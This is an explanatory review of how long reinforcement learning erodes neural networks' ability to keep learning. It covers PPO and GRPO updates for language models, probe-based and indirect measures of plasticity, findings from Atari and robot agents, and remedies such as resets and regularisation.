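# Loss of plasticity and feature collapse in long reinforcement learning of language agents

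## What are plasticity and feature collapse, and how are they measured?

Plasticity is a neural network's ability to learn something new from a fixed amount of further training. Long training can reduce that ability. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trace this finding back more than two decades. Much of the detailed research on this loss comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a network learns from trial and reward instead of from examples to copy.

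A late hidden layer of the network turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, and the output layer computes its answer from them. Feature collapse happens when the features come to vary along so few independent directions that very different inputs produce similar features.

Developers now train language models with RL for long periods and then expect to train them again to teach new tasks or correct their behaviour. A model could finish such a run with good scores but respond poorly to the next round of training, and the scores alone would not reveal this problem.

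### How RL updates a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, given the text so far. In RL terms the model is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and the action is the next token. Training repeats a cycle:

1. The policy generates several responses to each prompt in a batch. Each response is a rollout. For an agent that uses tools or browses the web, a rollout is a whole episode of many turns, with the environment's replies in between.
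2. A second model, or a program that checks the answer, gives each rollout a reward. RL with verifiable rewards is the variant in which a program does the checking.
3. The training code compares each reward with a baseline. The difference is the advantage: how much better the rollout did than expected.
4. An optimiser takes a gradient step, a small change to the weights that makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less so.

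The updated policy then generates the next batch. Rollouts are expensive, so it is tempting to take many gradient steps on each batch before sampling again. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that doing this with the plain method often produces destructively large changes to the policy. An earlier method had dealt with the problem by enforcing a trust region, a set of policies close enough to the sampling policy for the update to be safe. Their own method, PPO, replaces the constraint with something cheaper. It starts from the probability ratio of each action, here each token:

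$$r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. The numerator is its probability, given the text so far, under the policy now in training, which has weights $\theta$. The denominator is its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. The ratio starts at 1. PPO then maximises

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(r_tA_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

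where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ is a small number, typically 0.2. For a token with positive advantage, the objective stops growing once the ratio passes 1.2, so the gradient from that token disappears. For a token with negative advantage the same happens below 0.8. The minimum keeps the correction alive in the other direction: if a good token's ratio has fallen to 0.7, its gradient remains and pushes the probability back up. On seven simulated robot tasks, with 0 set to a random policy and 1 to the best result on each task, Schulman and colleagues scored 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit at all.

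The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping limits the objective's incentive to change the probability ratio but doesn't bound the ratio itself. All tokens share the same weights, so a step taken for one token can move another token's ratio well past the limit.

PPO usually computes its advantages with a value network (or critic), a second network that predicts the reward to come. For a language model this can be as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which drops the value network and compares each rollout with others sampled for the same prompt. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

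$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

When only the final answer earns a reward, every token in the rollout receives this same advantage. The full objective averages the clipped term over tokens and rollouts and subtracts a penalty:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big(\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

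Here $|o_i|$ is the length of rollout $i$ in tokens.

If a model produces four rollouts for one mathematics problem and only the first is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update therefore pushes the correct response up three times as hard as it pushes each wrong response down. For a token that started at probability 0.30, the upward push in the correct rollout stops once its probability passes 0.36, and the downward push in a wrong rollout stops once it falls below 0.24. If all four rollouts had succeeded, or all four had failed, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the group would provide no learning signal.

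Some researchers don't divide by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division gives extra weight to questions on which the rollouts mostly agree. One success among 64 rollouts gets an advantage of about 7.9, compared with 1.73 for one among four. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) subtract only the mean, so one success among four gets 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25.

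The last term of the objective is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It ties the policy to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before RL. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence at each token as

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

which is zero when the two models agree. For a token that has risen from 0.2 in the reference to 0.4 in the policy, the estimate is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. The coefficient $\beta$, 0.04 in that work, sets how much this costs.

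Clipping restrains how far the policy moves from the one that generated the current batch. That starting point changes with every batch, so many small steps can still take the policy far from where it began. The KL penalty restrains how far the policy moves from a reference policy, which stays fixed unless it is replaced. The iterative form of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* replaces it with the current policy at the start of each round. Some later recipes, such as that of *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omit the KL penalty.

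### Why the training data keep shifting

In RL the policy produces its own training data, unlike in ordinary supervised training, where the dataset is fixed. Each update therefore changes what the next batch contains. This drift is usually called non-stationarity, and *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes drift in the inputs from drift in the targets, which are the outputs the network is trained to produce.

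A language model's inputs are contexts, which consist of the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. When a policy starts writing longer solutions, its later tokens follow text that rarely appeared in earlier batches. Agents' inputs shift further because their actions determine what the environment returns. For example, a web agent that learns to get past a login page starts to reach pages absent from its earlier training data. *DeepSeekMath* gives some indirect evidence of the shift. It compared fine-tuning on correct answers sampled from the original model with fine-tuning on correct answers sampled from the current one. The two performed about equally well early on, but sampling from the current model did better later, which the paper attributes to the growing difference between the two models' outputs.

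The training targets also change. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele et al., 2024) describes this for PPO's value network, which must predict rewards that change whenever the policy improves. GRPO has no value network, but its advantages also shift as the policy improves, so the same text can produce a different update. In a group with one success out of four, a correct answer has an advantage of 1.73. Once the policy solves the same problem three times out of four, an identical correct answer has an advantage of 0.58, and the single failure has an advantage of −1.73.

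It is unclear which kind of drift causes the loss of plasticity. Klein and colleagues cite one group that found inactive neurons even when RL ran on a fixed dataset, which suggests that moving targets are the cause. Another group they cite links moving targets mainly to forgetting, arguing that new labels for old inputs require changing only the output layer.

### What can flatten a reward curve

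When average reward climbs for a thousand updates and then stalls or falls, the cause may be loss of plasticity. In that case, the rollouts still differ in reward and the gradients still point in a useful direction, but the same amount of training now achieves less. At least three other conditions produce a similar curve, and each needs a different remedy.

Forgetting is the loss of something the network had already learned. If a run moves from mathematics to coding, the reward on mathematics may drop because the new updates overwrite the old skill. *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes forgetting from loss of plasticity, in which training on earlier tasks leaves a network worse at later ones than a fresh network would be. A network can forget a great deal and remain fully plastic. To test whether it has, one can retrain it on the lost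 task and measure how long it takes to recover.

Entropy collapse is a loss of variety in what the policy samples. The entropy of a next-token distribution is

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary; researchers average it over many positions. It is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and zero when one token has all of it. As it approaches zero, the rollouts for a prompt become near copies of one another and earn the same reward, so GRPO's advantages vanish. The network might learn perfectly well from varied data, but it no longer generates any. PPO's designers allowed for an entropy bonus, an extra term in the objective that favours spread-out distributions.

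Features can collapse whether the policy's entropy is low or high. Moalla and colleagues found a high-entropy case in PPO agents trained on video games and simulated robots. Nearly every unit in the policy's last hidden layer had gone inactive, so the output depended only on a constant and the agent had the same near-uniform distribution over actions in every situation. Judged by entropy alone, the agent would have seemed to be exploring well.

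The remaining possibility is that the agent has nothing left to learn from the task, at least by this method. This is obvious when every rollout succeeds on every prompt. Gan and colleagues found a less obvious case in a web agent with 4 billion parameters that had already gone through supervised training. It completed 49.1% of its test episodes, and none of 18 GRPO configurations credibly improved on that. The same code and recipe gained 22 points on other tasks, selected because the agent succeeded more often when it sampled its actions than when it always took the most probable one. The gap between those two success rates, which they call headroom, came from the tasks and the starting policy. They conclude that GRPO can improve an agent only where this gap is positive. One benchmark of simple web tasks is limited evidence for such a strong rule, but the comparison does rule out a faulty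 pipeline. It also shows that an agent that fails about half its episodes can't necessarily learn to complete them through GRPO.

### Measuring plasticity directly

An ordinary test score cannot measure plasticity, because it records a model's answers at only one moment. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) argues that two models with the same answers may still differ in how much the next round of training changes them. In the experiment, pairs of copies of a small language model received the same rewards under different rules. Some copies began a new task performing worse than their twins but learned it faster.

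The direct method is to train the model on something new and watch. An experimenter saves a checkpoint, makes a copy, trains the copy on a probe task for a fixed budget, records how well it does, and throws the copy away. The main run continues from the saved weights as if nothing had happened. Repeating this with successive checkpoints gives a curve of plasticity over time. Lyle and colleagues put it formally:

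$$\mathcal{P}(\theta_t)=b-\mathbb{E}_{\ell}\big[\ell(\theta_t^*)\big]$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the weights at time $t$, $\theta_t^*$ are the weights after the fixed budget of probe training, $\ell$ is the loss (error) on a probe task drawn from some family, and $b$ is a baseline loss, included so that higher values mean more plasticity. The change over a run is $\mathcal{P}(\theta_t)-\mathcal{P}(\theta_0)$, where the baseline cancels out and a negative value means plasticity has fallen. In their experiments, they paused training every 5,000 steps and trained a copy of the network for 2,000 steps on each of ten random functions.

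The score can be the final loss or the area under the loss curve during probe training. In one network that Lyle and colleagues probed, the loss fell more slowly at later checkpoints but did not level off at a worse value. If probe training is long enough, slower checkpoints can catch up, and the final loss will not show the difference. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues use the area under the validation-loss curve, which is larger when improvement comes late, and they probe with a language kept out of the main training data. A held-out probe is also the same every time, whereas the tasks in the run may differ in difficulty, which makes the model's learning speed on them harder to compare.

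Factors other than plasticity can affect the result, and careful studies try to control for them. The optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients, so Schulz starts every probe with a fresh one. Schulz also rescales the hidden units to a standard size, because two networks can compute the same outputs from differently scaled weights and still train at different speeds. To avoid counting a head start as learning, Schulz averages performance over readings taken between 1 and 32 updates and subtracts performance before the first update. Transfer is harder to remove. If the main run teaches the network something useful for the probe, the network learns faster, which can hide a loss of plasticity.

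The comparison point differs between studies too. Klein and colleagues propose a definition that compares the trained network with one that starts from random weights. That works for a small game-playing agent. But nearly all of a language model's ability comes from pretraining, so almost any checkpoint will outperform random weights on a language task. Comparing the model with an earlier checkpoint of itself is more informative.

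Capacity loss is an older measure related to the probe measure. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) recorded the outputs of randomly initialised networks, trained each agent checkpoint to reproduce them, and measured the mean squared error left after 50,000 steps. They use "capacity loss" for the decline in a network's ability to fit targets, while Moalla and colleagues use it for the leftover error itself, so that a higher number means a less plastic network. For a policy, whose output is a distribution over actions, Moalla and colleagues measure the error as a KL divergence.

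Random targets favour no particular skill, but they are unlike anything a language model will have to learn. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), a thesis on the same phenomenon, suggests that networks can become better suited to some kinds of function and worse at others as they train. A network that scores poorly on random targets may therefore still learn the next realistic task quickly, so a probe that resembles the intended future training is more relevant.

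"Plasticity" can also refer to learning without training the model. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) freeze a model's weights and let the agent write notes, skills and tools for its later attempts at games such as chess. They define "agent plasticity" as the gain in held-out score per unit of learning cost, in points per 1,000 dollars. An agent could score well on this measure even if its weights had become very hard to train, or score poorly even if they were still easy to train.

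### Indirect measures

Probing costs a training run for every checkpoint. Several cheaper statistics come straight from the weights or from a batch of activations.

Effective rank counts the directions that the features use. An experimenter runs a fixed set of inputs through the network, records the features at one layer, subtracts their mean and computes the covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ give the amount of variation along each independent direction. Divided by their total, they become shares $p_k$ that sum to 1, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

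$$p_k=\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j\lambda_j},\qquad \text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big)$$

If a layer has four directions that each hold a share of 0.25, the entropy is ln 4 ≈ 1.386 and the effective rank is 4.0. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy falls to about 0.168 and the effective rank to about 1.18. The layer still has all four directions in the second case, but nearly all the variation between inputs lies along one of them.

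The participation ratio serves the same purpose with a different formula:

$$\text{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_k\lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}$$

It also ranges from 1 to the number of directions, and its values for the two examples are 4.0 and 1.06. As *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains, effective rank is more sensitive to the long tail of small eigenvalues, so the two measures can differ when many weak directions together account for a fair share of the variation.

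Other statistics are also called "effective rank" but behave differently. Klein and colleagues define it as the smallest number of singular values (the square roots of the eigenvalues, up to scale) whose sum reaches a set fraction of the total. With that fraction at 99%, the lopsided layer above has a rank of 4, whereas the entropy formula gives 1.18. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney count the singular values above a fixed threshold, after adjusting for the number of inputs but without dividing by the largest singular value. Their measure can therefore detect when all features shrink towards zero together, which a measure based on shares of the total would miss. Numbers from different papers are comparable only when the formula, layer and inputs match.

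A dormant unit is a neuron that contributes almost nothing. The usual score, as Klein and colleagues set it out, is the unit's average absolute activation over a set of inputs, divided by the average for all units in its layer:

$$s_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac1H\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|}$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ on input $x$ and $H$ is the number of units. A unit with an average activation of 0.004 in a layer that averages 0.8 scores 0.005, which is dormant at the common threshold of 0.01. The score misses the opposite fault. In networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, a unit that is always on has turned into a plain linear function. Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, therefore track the fraction of inputs on which each unit fires: near 0 it is dead, near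 1 it has stopped separating anything.

The simplest statistic is weight norm, the overall size of the weights. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) gives two reasons why a growing norm might hurt learning. Larger weights tend to go with a sharper loss landscape, where a step of a given size is more likely to overshoot. They can also saturate components such as attention and normalisation layers, so that the same step changes the output less than before.

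### Why indirect measures are clues

Each of these statistics has a plausible link to learning, but none has worked as a general measure of it. In the most direct test, Lyle and colleagues trained 128 small RL agents on simple image tasks, varying the task, inputs, optimiser and random seed, and measured plasticity by probing throughout training. Weight norm, feature rank, the number of inactive units and the rank of the weight matrices each correlated positively with plasticity in one setting and negatively in another. They reasoned that if any of these statistics were the single cause of plasticity loss, its correlation with plasticity would have the same sign in every setting.

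That reasoning may be slightly too strict. "Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks" (2024) found that weights grew alongside plasticity loss in every architecture it tested, but found no consistent relation between final weight norm and plasticity. It attributes this to saturation. Once all units are saturated, gradients stop flowing and the weights stop growing, so the most damaged networks need not have the largest weights. Weight growth could therefore cause plasticity loss even though the final norm does not reliably correlate with it. Someone monitoring training still cannot tell from the norm alone whether weight growth has damaged the network.

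Newer measurements support this. Robine and colleagues compared the standard statistics on two long sequences of image-classification tasks. On one, effective rank clearly distinguished the untreated network, which ended at 92 while the best-protected group kept between 257 and 333. On the other, the rank curves crossed too often to order the methods. There, contrary to the usual expectation, the methods with the most dormant units ended with the smallest weights. This is probably because dormant units receive no gradient to oppose weight decay, a routine pull towards zero. In the web agents of Gan and colleagues, late-layer rank rose and fell with skill at 4 billion parameters but not at 8 billion. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, still describe the causal mechanisms as not clearly identified.

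A very low feature rank is stronger evidence of a learning problem than a gradual decline in rank. If every input produces the same features, changing the output layer alone cannot make the network treat those inputs differently. Consistent with this, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney found that agents with very low feature rank did badly on hard games. A high rank did not ensure progress, so they judged a sufficient rank to be necessary for learning but not enough on its own. A fall from 300 directions to 250 does not show that the network has become worse at learning, and only a probe task can test whether it has.

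## What did long training do to smaller reinforcement learning agents?

Between 2020 and 2024, several research groups found that RL agents became less able to learn as training went on. The agents played Atari video games or controlled simulated robots, usually with networks of only a few layers. The groups gave the effect different names and attributed it to different parts of the network, but most studied agents with a value network that learns partly from its own predictions.

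This network, often called a Q-network, takes a situation $s$ and an action $a$ and predicts the total reward that will follow. Its training target is

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, $s'$ is the next situation, $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1, and $Q_{\text{old}}$ is a delayed copy of the same network. With a reward of 1, a discount of 0.99 and a best prediction of 10 for the next situation, the target is 10.9. Researchers call this bootstrapping. The targets move whenever the network changes, even if the game stays the same. Most of these agents also store past play in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. The replay ratio is the number of gradient steps they take per step of play.

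### Falling rank and lost capacity

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effective rank of agents' features, which is the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the sum of the singular values. In Atari agents that learned from a fixed log of earlier play, the rank often fell to between 20 and 100, out of a possible 512, and it still fell when the agents had four times as much data. Scores generally dropped along with the rank. In agents that gathered their own data, the rank fell sooner when the replay ratio was higher.

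Their control experiments point to bootstrapping as the cause. The rank still fell when the network only had to evaluate a fixed policy, but it stayed up when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with Monte Carlo returns, the rewards that the agent went on to collect. The rank also fell when they restarted the network from random weights before every new round of targets. This last result shows that features can collapse without loss of plasticity, because a freshly initialised network has lost no ability to learn. It learned low-rank features because its targets came from the previous network.

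A simplified model shows how the effect can build up. Kumar and colleagues treat each round of training as a smoothed fit to the targets, written as a matrix $A$. After $k$ rounds the predicted values are

$$Q_k=A\,(I+S+S^2+\dots+S^{k-1})\,R,\qquad S=\gamma P^{\pi}A$$

where $R$ holds the rewards and $P^{\pi}$ the probabilities of moving between situations under the policy. Suppose $S$ multiplies one direction by 0.9 and another by 0.6. Both have a weight of 1 after one round. After ten rounds the sums are about 6.5 and 2.5, so the first direction counts 2.6 times as much. They prove that the effective rank of this sum falls steadily when $S$ is positive semi-definite. Under weaker assumptions it trends downward but can rise between rounds.

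Lyle, Rowland and Dabney tested more directly whether networks lose the ability to fit new targets. They trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, replaced the targets with the outputs of a new random network, and repeated this 30 times with the same amount of training each time. Smaller networks became worse at fitting new targets, while networks with about a million parameters became better. In most Atari games, later checkpoints of three kinds of value-based agent were modestly worse at fitting random targets than earlier ones.

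Rank fell consistently only in games with sparse rewards, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent may play for a long time without scoring. In games with frequent rewards, agents became less able to fit new targets, but their rank did not fall consistently. The features of one agent on a sparse-reward version of *Pong* collapsed completely, and the agent started to learn the game only after they had recovered.

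### Too much training on early experience

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, traced the problem to the beginning of training. They let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on those points, and resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new data points.

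An agent that behaves badly also collects bad data, which could explain its failure to learn without any damage to the network. Researchers tested this explanation by giving the replay buffer of an agent that was failing because of a high replay ratio to a newly initialised copy. The copy learned quickly and approached the best possible performance, so the failing agent already had the data it needed but could not learn from it. In another task, a stuck agent was reaching the goal in about 2% of its attempts, so it also had successes to learn from.

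This failure may have a more specific cause than overfitting to early data. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hussing and colleagues that attributes it to value divergence. Early data cover few of the possible actions, so the network overestimates the value of the rest, and bootstrapping feeds the overestimates back into its targets.

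### Dormant units and long sequences of tasks

*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) tracked individual units and found that the share of dormant ones rose steadily during training. Most units that went dormant stayed dormant. Deleting them had no effect on the agent's score, so their dormancy mattered only for what the network might still have learned.

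Moving targets again seemed to make units go dormant. When Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier on fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell over time. When they periodically shuffled the labels, the number jumped at each shuffle. In RL on a fixed dataset, fewer units went dormant when the targets were fixed too. Making the network two or four times wider left the percentage of dormant units about the same.

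They then trained an agent at four times the usual replay ratio, which left it with many dormant units, and trained its network to reproduce the outputs of a better agent. The network became worse at this task with further training, while a randomly initialised network kept improving. This is strong evidence of lost plasticity, but weaker evidence that dormant units caused it, because the two networks also differed in many other ways, including the size of their weights.

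In all of the experiments above, the agent played one game or performed one task. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cycled value-based agents through a series of Atari games and found that the agents lost the ability to learn good policies. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) studied plasticity outside RL, using thousands of successive classification tasks made from ImageNet photographs. In the version published in *Nature*, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) report that standard methods gradually declined until they learned no better than a shallow network. The decline appeared across many variations of network and algorithm, and also in RL problems, including some with PPO. The image tasks show that a network can lose plasticity without bootstrapping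 or an agent that gathers its own data, though both can make the loss worse.

### How training might damage a network

Researchers have proposed at least six mechanisms. Several of them can operate at once, and one can lead to another.

**Dead units.** For a ReLU unit with weighted input $z=w\cdot x+b$, the gradient for the weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\delta\cdot\mathbf 1[z>0]\cdot x$$

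where $\delta$ is the error signal from the layers above. If $z$ is negative for every input, the gradient is always zero and ordinary training cannot switch the unit back on. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, connects this to the offset of a layer's inputs, meaning the distance of their average from zero divided by their spread. When the offset is large, the inputs form a tight cluster far from zero. The boundary between a unit's on and off regions then usually misses the cluster altogether, which leaves the unit on for every input or off for every input.

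**Growing weights.** Larger weights sharpen the loss landscape and saturate units. They also slow learning in normalised layers. Doubling the weights that feed a normalisation step leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient. An ordinary gradient step is then half as long and the weights are twice as large, so the weights change by a quarter as much relative to their size. *Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library of plasticity remedies and measures, describes this as a decay of the effective learning rate.

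**Sharp curvature.** The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along independent directions. With learning rate $\eta$ and curvature $\lambda$, one gradient step multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. At a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 5 halves the distance, but a curvature of 25 multiplies it by −1.5, so the step overshoots the minimum and ends farther from it.

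**Rank loss in the neural tangent kernel.** This kernel describes how training on one input changes the output for another. For a network $f$ with weights $\theta$, its entries are

$$K_{ij}=\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_j)$$

For squared error, a small gradient step changes the outputs by approximately $-\eta K(f-y)$. Suppose two inputs have the same unit-length gradient, so every entry of $K$ is 1, and the first output must rise by 1 while the second must fall by 1. The two corrections cancel, so neither output moves. As the kernel $K$ loses rank, there are more combinations of outputs that such a step can't change, however large the error.

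Wu et al. (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, derive both a collapse of the kernel's rank and a decay of the gradient in proportion to $1/k$ as training goes on. The rate makes intuitive sense for a replay buffer, because after $k$ equal batches the newest one makes up only $1/k$ of the stored data. Their remedy, Sample Weight Decay, restores the size of the gradient in agents that use replay, and it improved learning on simulated robots.

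Optimiser state can become stale when the task changes. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a much longer running average of their squares. If a change of task raises a gradient from 0.01 to 1, the short average adjusts much faster than the long one, so after ten updates with the standard settings, the step is about 6.5 times its normal size. This may matter little in practice. Nikishin and colleagues found that resetting the optimiser had almost no effect on their agents, because its averages adapted quickly.

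*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2026) connects the kernel to curvature. The researchers found that when a network failed on a new task, its Hessian had already lost most of its meaningful curvature by the start of that task. If $J$ is the matrix whose rows are the gradients for each input, the kernel is $JJ^\top$, while $J^\top J$ approximates the Hessian for squared error. These two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so when the kernel has lost rank, the loss surface is flat in most directions. Prakash and colleagues prove a more general form of this link for a linearised ReLU network.

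The loss surface can be very steep in a few directions and nearly flat in the rest. A learning rate low enough for the steep directions then makes almost no progress along the flat ones. This would explain why a single statistic, such as the largest eigenvalue, is not enough to describe the surface. In the kernel theory, dead units and low-rank features have a similar effect, since both reduce the number of independent ways the outputs can change. But the theory is a fuller account of how a damaged network fails to learn than of which part of training damaged it.

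### Results that complicate the account

Dormant units are a popular warning sign partly because they are easy to count, but the count can mislead. Norton's agents played *Pong* through an image encoder with fixed random weights, and only 3 to 6 of the 64 units in the next layer stayed alive. Subtracting the average screen from every input raised the number to between 59 and 63 and made learning much faster. In *Breakout*, a much lower learning rate also kept more units alive, but those agents scored worse. In an earlier study by Norton, some agents reached expert play in *Pong* after very long training, with as few as three live units. The networks were small and many comparisons used single runs, but the results are enough to show that the same count can go with good or poor learning.

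Counting dormant units by their activations is even less reliable in modern architectures. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, tested a network with layer normalisation and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Many units that the usual activation-based score marked as dormant still received large gradients, and the score missed others that received almost none. They replaced the activation in the score with the size of the gradient, which tracks more directly whether a unit can still change.

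Many experiments also use unusually harsh sequences of tasks. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), Liu and Mou trained a four-layer network on the same digit images with new random labels in each task. Its training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within about 50 tasks. They then blended each set of labels into the next. When each step covered half of the change, the decline was milder, and when each step covered 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. They also trained the first block of T5-small, a language model, on a series of ciphers. Its score on unseen text fell to 20% after 50 ciphers when the changes were abrupt, but gradual changes largely preserved it.

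Liu and Mou explain this with a moving loss landscape. If the minimum shifts only slightly, the weights remain in the valley around it and gradient descent can follow it. Their proof assumes a well-behaved valley and small changes, so it does not cover every slow drift. An RL run on one task probably resembles the gradual case, because the policy changes only slightly between batches. A switch from mathematics to web browsing, or from task training to safety training, is closer to an abrupt change.

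Bordne and Biedenkapp added random noise to simulated robots' observations and actions. They trained the agents with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns a policy alongside bootstrapped value networks, and measured their plasticity throughout training. On the two harder tasks, observation noise was associated with lower plasticity and more failures. On the easiest task, it left the networks more plastic, perhaps because it kept them from settling early on a simple behaviour.

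Much of the loss occurred very early in training, which doesn't fit a gradual decline. In the worst case, a noisy four-legged running task, the value predictions also diverged, and the unmodified agent never recovered. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that keeping value learning stable mattered more there than preventing overfitting to early samples. This ranking of causes is tentative because it rests on three tasks and five runs per setting. Still, some of what looks like plasticity loss in value-based agents may come from a feedback loop in value learning that GRPO, for example, doesn't have.

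### What the classic remedies achieved

The simplest remedy is to reset part of the network. Nikishin and colleagues periodically gave the last layers new random weights but kept the replay buffer. The table shows the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) for three agents at their best settings. Atari and robot scores use different scales.

| Agent and tasks | Layers reset | Without resets | With resets |
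|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SPR, Atari | last of 5 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, robots with direct state readings | all | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, robots with camera images | last 3 of 7 | 569 | 762 |

Performance dropped after each reset and then recovered, in some cases within a few thousand steps. At 32 updates per environment step, resets more than doubled SAC's performance. The replay buffer was essential because it let the reset layers relearn from everything the agent had seen, and emptying it at intervals seriously hurt performance. A language model has no comparable store for relearning what it learned in pretraining, so resetting whole layers would do far more damage.

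Sokar and colleagues reset only the dormant units. Their method, ReDo, gives each of these units new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. A fully inactive unit contributes nothing to the network's output before or immediately after the reset, so the output stays the same while the unit regains a gradient. Across 17 Atari games at a high replay ratio, ReDo scored better than layer resets or weight decay. Resetting random or highly active units instead made performance collapse. Liu and colleagues made the same kind of reset work in newer architectures by choosing units with small gradients.

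Alongside ordinary gradient descent, continual backpropagation reinitialises a small fraction of the less-used units continuously rather than at intervals. Dohare and colleagues found that only methods of this kind, which keep adding random variation, maintained plasticity indefinitely, and they concluded that gradient descent alone is not enough for sustained learning. That conclusion now looks too broad, because Prakash and colleagues later preserved plasticity with two penalties and no resets, and Liu and Mou did so by changing the data. Neither result shows that plasticity would last indefinitely, but both weaken the case that adding random variation is always necessary.

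A gentler approach pulls the weights back toward their starting values. Regenerative regularisation adds a penalty to the loss,

$$L'(\theta)=L(\theta)+\alpha\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

where $\theta_0$ are the initial weights. Shrink and perturb instead replaces $\theta$ with $(1-\beta)\theta+\beta\theta_{\text{new}}$, where $\theta_{\text{new}}$ is a fresh random draw. With $\beta=0.1$, the network keeps 90% of each weight and mixes in a tenth of a new one.

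Lyle, Rowland and Dabney applied the pull to outputs with InFeR, which attaches extra output heads to the features and trains them to reproduce scaled-up versions of their initial outputs. With InFeR, a basic agent that had never scored on *Montezuma's Revenge* outperformed a stronger agent without it. The method helped on average across 57 games but slowed learning in some, including *Asteroids*. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced or removed the slowdown in such games, which suggests that the constraint had been using up capacity the network needed.

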